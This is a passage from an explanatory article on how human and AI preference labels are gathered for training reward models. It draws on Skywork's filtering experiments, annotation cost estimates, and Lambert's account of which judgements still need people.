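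The gold labels clearly improved the filter. But if the 86% agreement rate holds for all 26 million pairs, people would still disagree with about 3.6 million of the labels.

### What the human labels added

Liu and colleagues also repeated the first stage with language models and reward models but no human guidance. The table shows average scores on reward model benchmarks:

| Labels used | At the start | After eight rounds |
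|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| AI filtering | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| AI filtering, with rejected labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided filtering | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided filtering, with rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added about 5 points with filtering alone and 8.5 points when the researchers also reversed rejected labels. Most of the AI judges dated from 2024 or 2025, and the strongest reasoning models were too expensive to use at this scale, so newer judges might narrow the gap.

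The finished reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. An earlier reward model from the same company, built on the same language model, averaged 69.1, and the best open competitor, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. Most of the benchmark labels come from automatic methods, but the new model also outscored the competitor on a test made of human votes from Chatbot Arena (77.3% to 64.2%).

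The new reward model also trained better policies. On four chat benchmarks, a policy based on Llama 3.1 averaged 40.9 with it and 34.4 with the best older reward model the researchers tried. The new model's data didn't come from the policy, so a large and varied dataset may make up for some of the disadvantage of off-policy responses. However, the researchers didn't compare it with fresh judgements of the policy's own answers.

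### Fewer, better comparisons or more of them

The Skywork results support spending more on each judgement. Adding 12 million pairs with their original labels barely improved the reward model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. In another experiment, the same annotators judged three similar sets of pairs with increasing amounts of help:

| What annotators had | Gain in average benchmark score |
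|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the pair and how to judge it | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and full instructions | 3.2 |

The sets themselves could differ by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be due to chance. Adding people to the process achieved little until they had clear criteria and a way to check the answers.

Meta's experience supports buying more annotation. Its reward models kept improving as the weekly batches arrived, and Touvron and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau, so they infer that more annotation would have helped further. But they didn't test whether spending the same money on having annotators take longer over each pair would have helped more. The summarization results from Ziegler and colleagues are too noisy to show whether more labels help. On news articles, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat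 the one trained on 30,000 but narrowly lost to the one trained on 15,000.

The (2p − 1)² rule gives a rough estimate of how much more a careful judgement is worth paying for. If a quick judgement is right 81% of the time and a checked one 95%, their values are 0.38 and 0.81, so the checked judgement is worthwhile if it costs less than about 2.1 times as much as the quick one. Gold labels justify paying more, because language models copy the mistakes in them into many other labels.

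The human-labelled set shouldn't be too small, for two reasons. First, each new policy makes new kinds of mistake, and old gold labels can't cover them all. Second, Skywork's annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may underrepresent minority preferences. A developer who cares about tone or contested values needs judgements from more people as well as more careful annotation.

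Skywork's human labelling was fairly cheap. The team made 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, or roughly 78,000 to 117,000 in total. At the reported 10 to 70 cents each, that comes to between $8,000 and $82,000. (The researchers who helped weren't paid for it.)

Liu and colleagues also offer a sample budget of $50,000, with prices of 50 cents for a gold label, 5 cents for a silver one and 1 cent for an automatically filtered pair. They suggest buying 50,000 gold labels, 500,000 silver labels and several million filtered pairs, but the gold and silver labels alone would cost $50,000. A plan that fits the budget is 30,000 gold labels ($15,000), 300,000 silver ones ($15,000) and 2 million filtered pairs ($20,000).

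### What people still judge

There is little public evidence about current practice. Lambert writes that, apart from comparisons, human data work now consists mainly of writing prompts and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do. He expects AI feedback to supply a larger share of preference data.

Developers can also do without annotators when the task is code that comes with tests or a precise instruction, as they can for mathematics. In Lambert's example, a user wants a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". The developer runs the prompt once with that condition and once without it, then records the poem written with the condition as the better answer to the full prompt. The label doesn't show which poem is more enjoyable to read.

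Written grading criteria can help judge some answers that are neither fully checkable nor purely a matter of taste. Liu and colleagues report that reward models that grade answers against such criteria led one recent benchmark just before Skywork's release. The best of them still beat Skywork's main model on factual accuracy (87.2 against 84.6), though it did worse at checking whether answers followed precise instructions (54.4 against 66.2). Criteria don't necessarily remove the need for comparisons, since developers can derive the criteria from human choices. The 2026 paper *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* does this for research reports.

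For the landlord email, a program can count the 120 words. A language model can look for phone calls the user never mentioned, with people checking a sample of its decisions. Annotators still have to judge whether the email is firm enough to get the boiler repaired without endangering the lease, and they need to see drafts from the latest model to do so.
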